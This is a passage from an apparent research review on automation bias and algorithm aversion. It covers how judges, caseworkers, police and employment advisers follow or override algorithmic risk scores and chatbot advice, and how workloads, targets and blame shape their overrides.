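In the last stage, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers randomly gave 474 of them advice from a fair AI and 477 advice from a discriminatory AI, while 460 decided alone. Participants first stated their own preferences. Those with an AI saw a grade for each of the applicant's characteristics and an overall grade. The instructions warned users of the discriminatory AI that relying on it might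 lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two AIs equally often, but neither had much influence on their choices. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, and on average those with an AI earned no more than those without. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. This fits the usual definition of algorithm aversion, since participants gave up money by discounting the advice.

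The advice still changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals deciding alone favoured women. Those advised by the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those advised by the discriminatory AI favoured men. The discriminatory AI also shifted choices against Italian applicants, while the fair AI did not remove bias over nationality. An AI with a weak influence on each decision can produce a clear pattern across thousands of them if it always pushes in the same direction, because participants' own preferences mostly pull in different directions.

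EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's short account of the experiment, reports that overseers were just as likely to follow one kind of AI as the other but leaves out how seldom they followed either. Ignoring advice needs a different remedy from trusting it too much, since a warning against excessive trust would do little for people who already ignore most of the advice.

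Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the discriminatory one more when it agreed with them. Their data support this only in a limited sense. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices to the same extent whether they had a fair AI, a discriminatory AI or no AI. If a machine sways people slightly and their own preferences stay the same, they will necessarily follow its advice more often when it matches those preferences. The AI neither gave participants licence to discriminate more nor restrained them.

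Participants in an American experiment followed a biased AI much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people four minutes to pick three of five job candidates for interview. Two white men and two men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic) had equally good CVs. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so an attentive participant had to choose two from one group and one from the other.

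For well-paid jobs, people who saw no recommendations chose two white men 49 percent of the time. This rose to 90 percent when a simulated AI recommended only white men, and fell to 9 percent when it recommended only candidates of colour. A milder bias, based on how three real language models ranked CVs, moved the figure to 75 or 25 percent, depending on its direction. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor shifted their choices by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only candidates of colour.

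Since the candidates were equally qualified, nothing in their CVs contradicted the advice. Participants who used the AI's suggestion as a tie-breaker made no mistake about any individual. The discrimination was in the pattern of recommendations, and each participant saw only a few rounds. The professionals in the European experiment had more reasons to resist the advice. They had just written down their own preferences, the applicants differed in visible ways, and the researchers had told them about the AI's bias. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered most, but close contests between good candidates are not unusual in recruitment.

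### When a language model writes the advice

Unlike a fraud score, which covers one question, a chatbot based on a large language model can answer questions about income rules, immigration status and medical costs, all in the same assured tone. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* gives this consistent tone as one reason users who cannot check an answer may struggle to judge it.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot's advice on 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps. The caseworkers do not decide claims, but they are supposed to catch a chatbot's errors before those mistakes reach a client. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions without looking anything up. A control group of 31 worked without the chatbot. The other 94 saw its suggestion with every question, and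 the researchers set in advance what share of the suggestions were right, from 53 to 100 percent.

Caseworkers got 49 percent right on their own, 57 percent with the least accurate chatbots, and 76 percent with chatbots that were at least 96 percent accurate. They would have scored close to 100 percent if they had copied the best chatbots' answers. Gosciak and colleagues call this gap the "AI underreliance plateau".

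The same caseworkers also relied too much on wrong suggestions. On the 35 questions that some participants saw with a wrong suggestion, unaided caseworkers were right 38 percent of the time. A wrong suggestion lowered this by 18 percentage points, and a correct one raised it to 73 percent. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, where it fell by about two-thirds. Overall, caseworkers gave the right answer after about a fifth of the wrong suggestions and a wrong answer after just over a quarter of the correct ones. At those rates, passing the chatbot's answers straight to the client would produce fewer errors than having caseworkers review them, unless the chatbot were wrong more than half the time.

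That comparison puts the caseworkers at a disadvantage, because they said only about half the questions resembled their daily work, and in their offices they could have opened the policy manual. But it shows how automation bias and algorithm aversion can appear in the same person within an hour. Caseworkers reported following about 70 percent of the suggestions, and the rate did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). People who cannot tell good suggestions from bad, and who follow most but not all of them, will accept some bad ones and reject some good ones even if they have no special attitude to machines.

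People follow a chatbot even more closely when they solve puzzles. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people let a chatbot's answer replace their own thinking. Their three experiments involved more than 1,300 people and nearly 10,000 trials, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in one experiment with 359 participants, those who used the chatbot followed 92.7 percent of its correct answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones.

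These participants had some ability to tell the chatbot's correct answers from its wrong ones. They rejected 20 percent of the wrong answers and 7 percent of the correct ones, which in signal detection terms is a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 0.6. On a yes/no task, people who rejected answers at these rates would reduce errors only if the chatbot were wrong more than about 27 percent of the time. The figures cover only puzzles on which people used the chatbot, so they may leave out people who already felt sure of the answer.

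Study participants with access to a chatbot became more confident in their answers, even when its advice was wrong, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. If the same is true of officials, asking them how sure they are would be a poor way to find decisions that need review.

### What makes people defer or resist

Whether people follow a machine's advice seems to depend less on the quality of the advice than on other features of the situation. Professionals followed the fair and the discriminatory AI equally often, and caseworkers agreed with good and bad chatbots at about the same rate. Sele and Chugunova's participants intervened least when the recommendations were worst.

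People resist a machine's advice most readily when they can see a reason to. The Dutch participants had a written assessment beside the score and overwhelmingly preferred the assessment, whereas Wilson and colleagues' participants had nothing that favoured one qualified candidate over another. Officials usually have to search a file for contrary evidence, and the attention account predicts that they will search less if the machine is usually right. A language model that summarises the file could make this worse by leaving out a document that contradicts its recommendation, because the official would have to go back to the file to learn that the document existed.

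People with a firm opinion, like the police officers, are also more likely to resist advice, whether or not their opinion is correct. Experience did not reliably help people judge advice. Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers' years on the job were only weakly related to their accuracy. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to accept faulty answers, while people who enjoyed thinking hard, or who did well on tests of solving unfamiliar problems, rejected faulty answers more often.

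Time pressure and money affected deference less than one might expect. Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle and, in another experiment, offered financial incentives. Both changed overall performance, but faulty advice lowered accuracy under all these conditions. A busy office can impose more pressure than a 30-second limit on a puzzle, so these experiments do not settle how workload affects officials.

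Past experience with a system probably can make people either more or less willing to follow its advice. A visible failure makes people wary, as the Dutch civil servants were after the benefits scandal, and that wariness can extend to unrelated systems. A long run of good advice should have the opposite effect. Gosciak and colleagues found weak evidence of this within a single session, where caseworkers were more likely to agree with the chatbot the more often they had already agreed with it. Officials who use the same tool for years have far more time to form this habit than anyone in these experiments.

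## What do officials do with algorithmic recommendations at work?

In the experiments described so far, nobody went to jail or lost custody of a child because of a participant's answer, and few participants used a tool for more than an hour. Field studies follow officials who use a tool on real cases for months or years. Researchers can seldom tell whether a particular decision was right, but they can see how often officials depart from the tool's recommendations, and in a few places they have determined whether those departures help.

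### A new default for Kentucky's judges

Judges in Kentucky had long received a prediction of each defendant's risk when a new state law added a recommendation in June 2011. The law's default was that judges should release defendants with low or moderate risk scores without money bail, a sum that a defendant must post to leave jail. Because judges still received the predictions, the law created a rare chance to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it.

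Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 142,000 bail decisions from before and after judges got new recommendations in low- and moderate-risk cases. The study compared the change in those cases with the change in high-risk cases, which got no new recommendation. Decisions without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, an increase of about half. Judges already had the same predictions before the recommendations, so better information should not explain the rise.

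Some judges may have ignored the risk levels until the law changed, so part of the effect could come from their seeing them for the first time. Albright checked this by examining people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. A judge should be able to tell that such a person is low risk without an algorithm, yet decisions without money bail still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from a starting rate of 66 percent.

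Albright argues that the default recommendation let judges share the blame with the legislature that wrote it if a defendant they released committed a violent crime. The data fit this explanation but contain no direct evidence of what the judges were thinking.

The same default raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. If every judge had followed every recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to be released without money bail, because they had higher risk scores on average, but the actual gap was 9.3 points.

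Most of the racial difference in overrides lay between judges, so looking for prejudice in one judge's overrides would miss most of it. When Albright allowed each judge to have a different response to the law, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Some judges may still have followed the default for white defendants and overridden it for Black defendants with the same score. But judges with more Black defendants also responded less to the recommendation. When the share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher, the response was about 4 points smaller. A uniform rule that some counties adopt and others ignore can create a racial gap across a state even if each judge treats Black and white defendants alike.

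In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), a study of the same reform, the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that judges changed their bail decisions at first but then drifted back towards their old habits. The share of defendants released from jail rose only slightly. The reform would have looked much more successful in a study that covered only the first few months.

### Which judges improve on the algorithm

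The Kentucky evidence shows that recommendations can influence judges' decisions, but not whether the judges who resisted them were right to do so. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined that question in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using decisions from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* dates those decisions to between October 2016 and March 2020.

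The city's tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention only for people with the top score for a new arrest, about 16 percent of cases. Judges overrode about 12 percent of the recommendations to release and more than half of the recommendations to detain, or 18 percent of all recommendations. In 1,000 cases, that means judges detained roughly 100 people the tool recommended releasing and released roughly 80 it recommended detaining.

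Some of those overrides only reflect a different view of how many people should be in jail. To account for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80 of 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if she had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If more of her 80 miss court or get arrested, she picked the wrong people to override, however strict or lenient she is. In signal detection terms, the comparison measures her ability separately from her threshold.

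The selective labels problem arises here too, because the algorithm's 80 include some people she kept in jail. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so her more lenient colleagues had released similar people. The researchers used those colleagues' records to estimate the missing outcomes.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Overriding therefore fails the break-even condition for most of these judges, but a rule that banned it would also lose the gains from the few who improved on the algorithm.

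Those few judges would be hard to identify from their CVs. They resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants. The one notable difference in background was that far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They also differed in how they handled facts that the tool did not use. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to jail other defendants who were low-risk, with no detectable improvement in results.

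These findings contrast with those from Dane County, Wisconsin, where the algorithm did not clearly beat the judges at any weighting of the two kinds of error. The studies differ in their cities and tools, but also in their methods. The Dane County researchers assumed little about the people judges had detained and accepted wide ranges of uncertainty. When Angelova and colleagues made similarly cautious assumptions, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. Their more precise answer therefore depends on the estimates they drew from lenient judges. They got similar results using several ways of making those estimates and several definitions of misconduct.

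Their method also needs a decision with one legitimate aim. The law in this city told bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Sentencing judges may also consider blame and mercy, and in *State v. Loomis* the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed them to use a risk score only if it did not determine the sentence. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of sentencing in Virginia by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac. When Virginia gave its judges risk scores, they passed longer sentences on people with high scores and shorter ones on people with low scores. But they were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less as time went on. The reform did not bring the expected gain in public safety. Many people would call leniency towards the young good judgment, though it looks like an error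 if the only aim is to prevent crime.

### A score that judges see in only some cases

Kentucky's reform took effect across the whole state at once, whereas in a Dane County trial, researchers withheld the Public Safety Assessment from judges in some cases over 30 months between 2017 and 2019. Kosuke Imai and colleagues wrote the trial's first report, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Lee and colleagues say it found little overall effect on what judges decided or what defendants did afterwards.

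This fits the override rates from the same trial, which were only slightly lower when judges saw the recommendation. Judges would have made most of the decisions that matched it even if they had not seen it.

The trial's design may also hide part of the effect. A judge who sees scores on some days may learn which facts raise them and apply that knowledge on days without scores, which would make the two groups of cases look more alike. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used data from the trial to simulate judges with biases of this general kind and examined how an experiment's design can change the measured effect.

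### Screening calls about children

Child protection staff in the United States often decide from a phone report whether to investigate a family or "screen out" the report. According to *Better Together?* (2025), by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. Several counties have adopted algorithmic scores in the hope of improving these decisions.

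Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced its Family Screening Tool in 2016. The tool rates the risk that a child will later be removed from home on a scale from 1 to 20, and the highest scores lead to an investigation by default. The county later found that a technical fault had been feeding the model wrong values for some inputs, so call workers had been seeing scores that were too high or too low. Because the errors were unplanned and often mild, Maria De-Arteaga and her colleagues could use them to check whether workers treated faulty scores differently from correctly calculated ones.

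Lee and colleagues report that workers were less likely to follow the tool when it displayed a wrong score, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. This is some of the best evidence that human oversight can work as its supporters hope. The workers did not know about the fault, but they probably noticed that the score did not fit the family because they could compare it with the caller's account and the county's records. By contrast, the caseworkers who reviewed a chatbot's advice on food stamps had to answer without looking anything up.

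*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found no evidence that longer-serving staff were better at making up for the wrong scores. But senior staff were far more likely than less senior colleagues to order an investigation when the score and other features of the case were the same.

The workers' discretion may also have made the county's decisions more equal. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues estimated that the gap between the shares of Black and white children under investigation would have been 20 percentage points if the tool had decided alone, compared with 9 with the workers' decisions. Discretion widened a racial gap in Kentucky, so the contrast is a good reason to distrust any general claim about whether human oversight reduces discrimination. We also can't tell from a smaller gap whether workers left the right families alone.

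### "A very neutral number"

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on transcripts of 41 video-recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see a new risk score. Unlike records of decisions, the transcripts can show what staff said to each other when the score came up.

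Teams would review the family's history and the new report, discuss them and reach a view before opening the score. The whole process took about 12 minutes per report. The score, again from 1 to 20, estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years. A score below 9 meant a chance under 5 percent, and the top score meant 35 percent. The screen also showed these percentages, but caseworkers discussed only the score out of 20.

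When a score matched the team's view, someone said it made sense and the meeting moved on. The researchers found no case in which anyone questioned a score that supported the team. Scores in the middle frustrated people. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described such scores as useless. Teams had to decide whether to investigate, and a 12 did not favor either choice. They could have agreed beforehand to investigate any risk above, say, 10 percent, but no team did.

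Caseworkers discussed the score most when it differed from their own judgment, and they usually concluded that the score was wrong. They argued that it gave too much weight to old history or to things like alcohol, or that it could not reflect what they knew about the family. Some objections were sound, because the model used no information from the current report and so a child's new injury could not affect the score. Others were based on guesses. Teams assumed a parent's criminal record would raise the score, although the model contained no criminal records, and some staff admitted they had not read the training material.

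Only two scores, a 16 and a 20, changed a decision. In both cases the team had planned to screen the report out and then reconsidered. Across all the reports, the researchers found no significant association between the score and the decision to investigate.

Caseworkers welcomed the scores that agreed with them and explained away the rest. This looks like selective adherence, but they had formed their views before seeing the scores, using evidence the model lacked, so it was reasonable for them not to change their minds often. We cannot tell from the transcripts whether they should have done so more than twice, because the study did not follow what happened to the children. The study also covered only one county, soon after the tool was introduced, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

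Risk scores have had more effect on decisions elsewhere. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial covering 4,752 child welfare referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors received the score alongside the usual case records, children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to enter foster care or receive services, and little changed for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no sign that racial disparities grew. The fall in reports is encouraging, but it may partly reflect the removal of children from the homes that prompted the first reports.

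In both counties, only the extreme scores mattered. They mattered much more in Northampton, perhaps because supervisors there saw the scores while still forming a view. The effects are small when averaged over many places. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, compared records from 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting a risk model during investigations was associated with a fall of about 1 percent in confirmed maltreatment, mostly among children at low risk and among Black and Hispanic children.

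### How social workers describe what they do

Snow interviewed 13 people who work in children's services at four sites in Britain and the United States for *From satisficing to artificing*. Nine described combining an algorithmic tool with their own judgment, five said it made no difference to their decisions, and one described deferring to it. The numbers add up to more than 13 because some people did different things in different situations.

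The interviewee who deferred had said earlier that the tool would never guide her decision. Snow then described a case in which the interviewee had met a child and was not worried, but the tool raised five warning flags. She said she would investigate at once. Snow suspects that this was caution more than trust in the software. No interviewee described dropping a case against their own judgment because the tool rated it low. Both of the changes in Douglas County were also towards investigating.

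People who combined the tool with their own judgment tended to know what data it used and to admit that their own judgment had limits. Those who ignored it often misunderstood it. Being able to act on the tool's faults also seemed to matter. Two practitioners worked with the same British system, and both knew that its data were out of date. One ignored the tool. She had complained repeatedly without result, and had once visited a school about a high-risk child and learned that the child had died. The other had joined a pilot to improve the data. She used the flags to identify children, then asked schools and other agencies for current information before each meeting.

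Thirteen interviews are too few to establish how common these practices are. Five of the 13 interviewees were not yet using the tool in their daily work and were describing what they expected to do. People who approve outputs without reading the file are also unlikely to tell an interviewer so. But the interviews suggest that most of these staff don't believe they are simply following or ignoring the tool. Seven of the nine who combined the tool with their own judgment also let irrelevant factors influence them, such as a bad outcome in a similar case the week before.

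### Faces, violent partners and jobseekers

Police and employment offices have produced both the highest and the lowest rates of disagreement in Europe's better-known systems.

London's Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Cameras compared passers-by with a list of wanted people, and officers reviewed each possible match before stopping anyone. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the later trials and analysed 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 of them and judged 26 credible. They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22 to check their identities. Fourteen of the people they stopped were the wrong person.

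Officers rejected 16 of the computer's suggestions, or 38 percent, so they were not rubber-stamping them. But nearly two-thirds of the identity checks showed that the match was wrong. Nobody checked the people whom officers let pass, so we don't know how many of the rejections were correct. Comparing a blurred face with a photograph is hard, and these officers had little other information.

In Spain, the police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man reported for domestic violence will attack the same woman again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the system assigns a risk level, which determines how much protection the woman gets. Officers can raise the level if they think it is too low. The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the automatic level in about 95 percent of cases.

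Polish employment advisers changed the computer's category for a jobseeker even less often, in 0.58 percent of cases, according to figures that the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, published from government data.

The Polish questionnaire is unlikely to have been right 99.4 percent of the time, so rubber-stamping is the most likely explanation. Still, the figure may understate the advisers' influence, because staff in both Poland and Spain entered the answers from which the computer calculated its result. An adviser who thought someone needed more help could record a vague answer that led to a better category, and this would not count as an override. The sociologists Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin saw something similar in an American police department and a criminal court. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of their work, new tools tended to move discretion to places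 where it was harder to see.

### Two scores for the same applicant

Public agencies would have trouble justifying an experiment that deliberately gave some people worse scores. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in admissions at a selective American university by building two models with the same design, trained on slightly different past data. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they placed more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, the admissions officer saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

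Applicants who happened to get the better of their two scores were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted, even when the scores were far apart. Arbitrary choices in building the model therefore did not affect who was admitted, on average. This is reassuring, but it also suggests that the score contributed little to the decisions. Both groups had a score, however, so the experiment does not show what would happen without one.

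The officers were professionals who had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university had told them to treat the score as a rough signal. A benefits officer with a two-page form and a default to approve is in a very different position.

### Why some officials rarely depart from the output

Known rates for systems in actual use, including the trials in Dane County and Utah, span almost the whole range from never to half the time.

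| System | What the official receives | Share of outputs the official departs from |
|---|---|---|
| Polish employment offices | Category of support | 0.58% |
| VioGén, Spain | Risk level | about 5% |
| Mid-Atlantic bail court | Recommendation to release | about 12% |
| Dane County bail court | Release or cash bail | about 25% |
| London facial recognition trials | Possible match | 38% |
| Utah bail courts | Release or bail | about 52% |
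| Mid-Atlantic bail court | Recommendation to detain | over 50% |

Officials respond differently partly because their tasks differ. In Poland and Spain, the computer produced a finished classification that stood unless someone stepped in, so agreeing took no effort. A bail judge has to make a decision in any case. A bare score leaves even more to the official, and caseworkers in Douglas County could disregard a score of 12 because it did not commit them to any action. The clearest evidence comes from Kentucky, where judges changed their decisions when the state turned a prediction they already had into a default.

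Officials also depart from recommendations more often when they have information that the algorithm lacks. Utah's judges could read sworn statements about the arrest, Allegheny's workers had the caller's story, and admissions officers had the essays. The extra information helped in Allegheny, where it bore directly on the family's situation. Most of the mid-Atlantic judges did not use theirs well, and it did harm where judges took an out-of-state address for a sign of danger.

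Professional standing probably matters too, though there is less evidence for this. Judges expect to decide for themselves, and those in Virginia could stop paying attention to the scores without permission. Brayne and Christin found considerable resistance to new tools among police and court staff. An employment adviser has much less independence. Child welfare caseworkers also have a weaker institutional position than judges, as Eiermann and colleagues note. Yet those in Douglas County hardly ever deferred to the score, although they showed no hostility to it. Their county's established practice of deciding as a group may have given them the confidence that judges get from their office.

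Some mistakes are more visible than others. If a judge releases someone who commits a murder, the newspapers will report it, but if she jails someone who would have caused no trouble, nobody will ever know. A recommendation shields judges who follow it from blame and exposes those who don't. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual practice. The rate of missed court dates and new arrests barely changed, so the public benefited very little from the increased compliance.

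## What pressures do institutions put on the person who decides?

Elected judges have voters to think about, but most officials who review algorithmic recommendations have a manager, who sets their caseload, their paperwork and the consequences of a mistake. An official who is fairly sure that a recommendation is wrong can therefore still have good reasons to approve it. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the algorithm that sorted Polish jobseekers, notes that earlier research concentrated on people's cognitive limits and largely neglected these working conditions.

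### Minutes per case

Checking whether a recommendation is right means reading the file, which takes longer than agreeing with it. Agencies often introduce algorithms to get through more cases, so staff may have less time for each one just as their job changes from deciding to checking. According to AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automated welfare services, new systems often change tasks and responsibilities while the organisation's other demands are also shifting.

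In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every one, and found this frustrating and ineffective. Others looked for borderline marks, or for the kinds of answer they expected the AI to get wrong. The workshops show that an instruction to check everything quickly becomes unrealistic when time is short. The researchers ran them to collect ideas for better software, so the results can't be used to estimate how many more errors an agency's staff would catch with more time.

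Staff in Polish employment offices rarely changed a jobseeker's category, mainly because they lacked time, according to *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions.

An algorithm can also create work. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes caseworkers doing "repair work" (restoring procedures and decisions that an algorithm has disrupted) within their usual limits on time and resources. They may spend any time the software saves on these repairs instead of on checking its output. A cap on caseloads would help only if managers let staff spend the time it frees on each case file.

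### Targets and budgets

The Polish government paid employment offices extra if they scored well on its efficiency measures, and offices could pass the money on to staff as bonuses. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Marianna Zieleńska describe how these payments affected the way offices treated three categories of jobseeker. The first category was for people likely to find work soon, and the second was for people who needed help and seemed likely to benefit from it. The third was for people with serious difficulties, such as illness or addiction, who could not join most programmes.

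The law let offices place a first-category jobseeker on a second-category programme in exceptional cases. One senior manager encouraged staff to use this exception for motivated clients, a practice he called "picking raisins", because they would probably find jobs and improve the office's figures. Advisers saw people in the second category up to once a week, but some people in the third only twice a year. One adviser considered it a big advantage that she did not have to take care of the third group, because this left her more time for people she could help.

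Staff therefore still had discretion under the targets. They had little reason to use it to move a person with an addiction up to the second category, where a failure to find work could count against the office, but they had good reason to make exceptions for people who would do well anyway. A scarcity of places also discouraged corrections, because an adviser who corrected someone's category would still have had to find a programme with room for them.

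Spatola, a social psychologist, argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) that time pressure, productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it rational to rely on a machine. Staff may also adopt an employer's priorities without being offered a bonus. According to EDPS, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment tended to do so. EDPS adds that targets in Australia's Robodebt scheme rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy.

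Managers have good reason to want speed, since claimants may be unable to pay the rent while they wait for a decision. But if an agency counts completed cases and not mistakes, an employee who stops to investigate a doubtful recommendation looks less productive than a colleague who approves it.

### When disagreement takes more work

The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend which migrants' cases staff should act on next. *Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Privacy International, describes documents the group obtained about the tool after a year of requests. The documents show that officials must give an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept one. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group asks what would stop officials with targets and a backlog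 from rubber-stamping the recommendations.

The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling from the UK's information regulator, reports the Home Office's statement that it had no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encouraged staff to reject unsuitable ones. The department also said that an acceptance has no effect until someone enters the action in the main casework system. If so, accepting also takes some work, and the difference in effort between accepting and rejecting is smaller than the form alone suggests.

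The regulator accepted this account, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents, not whether staff reviewed cases properly. An office with no target for accepting recommendations may still have a target for completed cases. In a statement that Privacy International published with a complaint to the regulator, lawyers for migrants say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without recording any reasons. The 94-page complaint calls these features "design nudges", according to Computer Weekly. Measuring their effect would require comparing rejection rates under different forms.

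When officials must explain an override, the agency can learn where its algorithm fails, and a supervisor may notice if someone makes exceptions only for one group. But an approval can be just as wrong or prejudiced, and if only overrides need an explanation, approval becomes the easier choice whenever an official is unsure. Officials with strong evidence may still override the algorithm, as Allegheny County's call workers showed when they resisted faulty scores.

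Managers can make overrides risky for the person who decides, in addition to the paperwork involved. According to the EDPS, some local managers in Poland discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Those authorities can ask a manager to explain every recorded override, whereas a wrong approval looks like any other completed case until somebody investigates it.

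The ministry had given these managers contradictory instructions. It wanted more uniform decisions, but it also described the tool as advice and left the final say to staff. AlgorithmWatch found that practice varied with the culture of each office. In many offices, staff in effect let the computer decide, while in others they treated its result as one part of a broader assessment. Some staff adjusted the category to suit the jobseeker's expectations. The offices all had the same software and the same law, so neither can explain these differences.

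### Missing information and fading skills

Some officials do not know whether they may disagree with an algorithm's result. EDPS reports that Polish advisers had little training and no clear guidance on when or how to override a category, and that the screen made it hard to judge whether the result suited the person. Courts in Spain's Basque Country have used a scale that predicts severe violence by a partner, but judges and police there reportedly often lacked the training to interpret it, and some followed it uncritically. These accounts do not compare trained with untrained staff, so the effect of training is uncertain.

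The official may also never learn the facts that would justify an override. A Polish adviser had to record a jobseeker's main obstacle to work as one of 22 options, often in an office shared with other staff and clients. Someone with an addiction or a violent partner may not want to talk about it there.

Officials can also lose the skills they need to disagree with a computer, because somebody who mostly approves its results gets less practice at working out a decision from the file. The agency still relies on that person to deal with the cases the computer gets wrong.

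In the best-known example, which Elish recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly manually. One pilot raised the nose and the plane stalled. Lowering the nose to recover from a stall is basic pilot knowledge, but the crew did not keep it down long enough, and all 228 people on board died. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus planes, and Elish notes that automation researchers have long found that unused skills fade. We cannot tell from one crash how much was due to lack of practice rather than to panic, contradictory alarms, and controls that hid each pilot's actions from the other.

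Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors still did some examinations without it, and in those they found a precancerous growth in 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before the clinics introduced the AI. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients may explain some of the fall.

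Relying on a tool can also make people less vigilant. Spatola says his research showed that people came to rely more over time on tools that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. The same may happen to caseworkers, but an agency could find out only by testing them on cases without the tool. New recruits are a harder problem, because they may never learn to decide a case alone.

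### An illustrative model of blame

Officials also have to consider what will happen to them if they are wrong. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability $q$ that the advice is wrong. Let $b_f$ be the blame she expects for following wrong advice, $b_o$ the blame for a wrong override, and $t$ the extra effort of overriding. If she follows the advice, her expected cost is $q \cdot b_f$. If she overrides it, the cost is $(1-q) \cdot b_o + t$. She therefore overrides only if

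$$q > \frac{b_o + t}{b_f + b_o}$$

If the person deciding would be blamed equally for wrongly following the advice and for wrongly overriding it, and overriding takes no extra effort, she overrides whenever she thinks the advice is more likely wrong than right. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate what happens when the blame is unequal.

| Official | $b_f$ | $b_o$ | $t$ | Overrides only if $q$ exceeds |
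|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | 2 | 8 | 1 | 90% |
| Same caseworker, no extra paperwork | 2 | 8 | 0 | 80% |
| Same caseworker, more paperwork | 2 | 8 | 2 | 100% |
| Judge advised to release | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10% |

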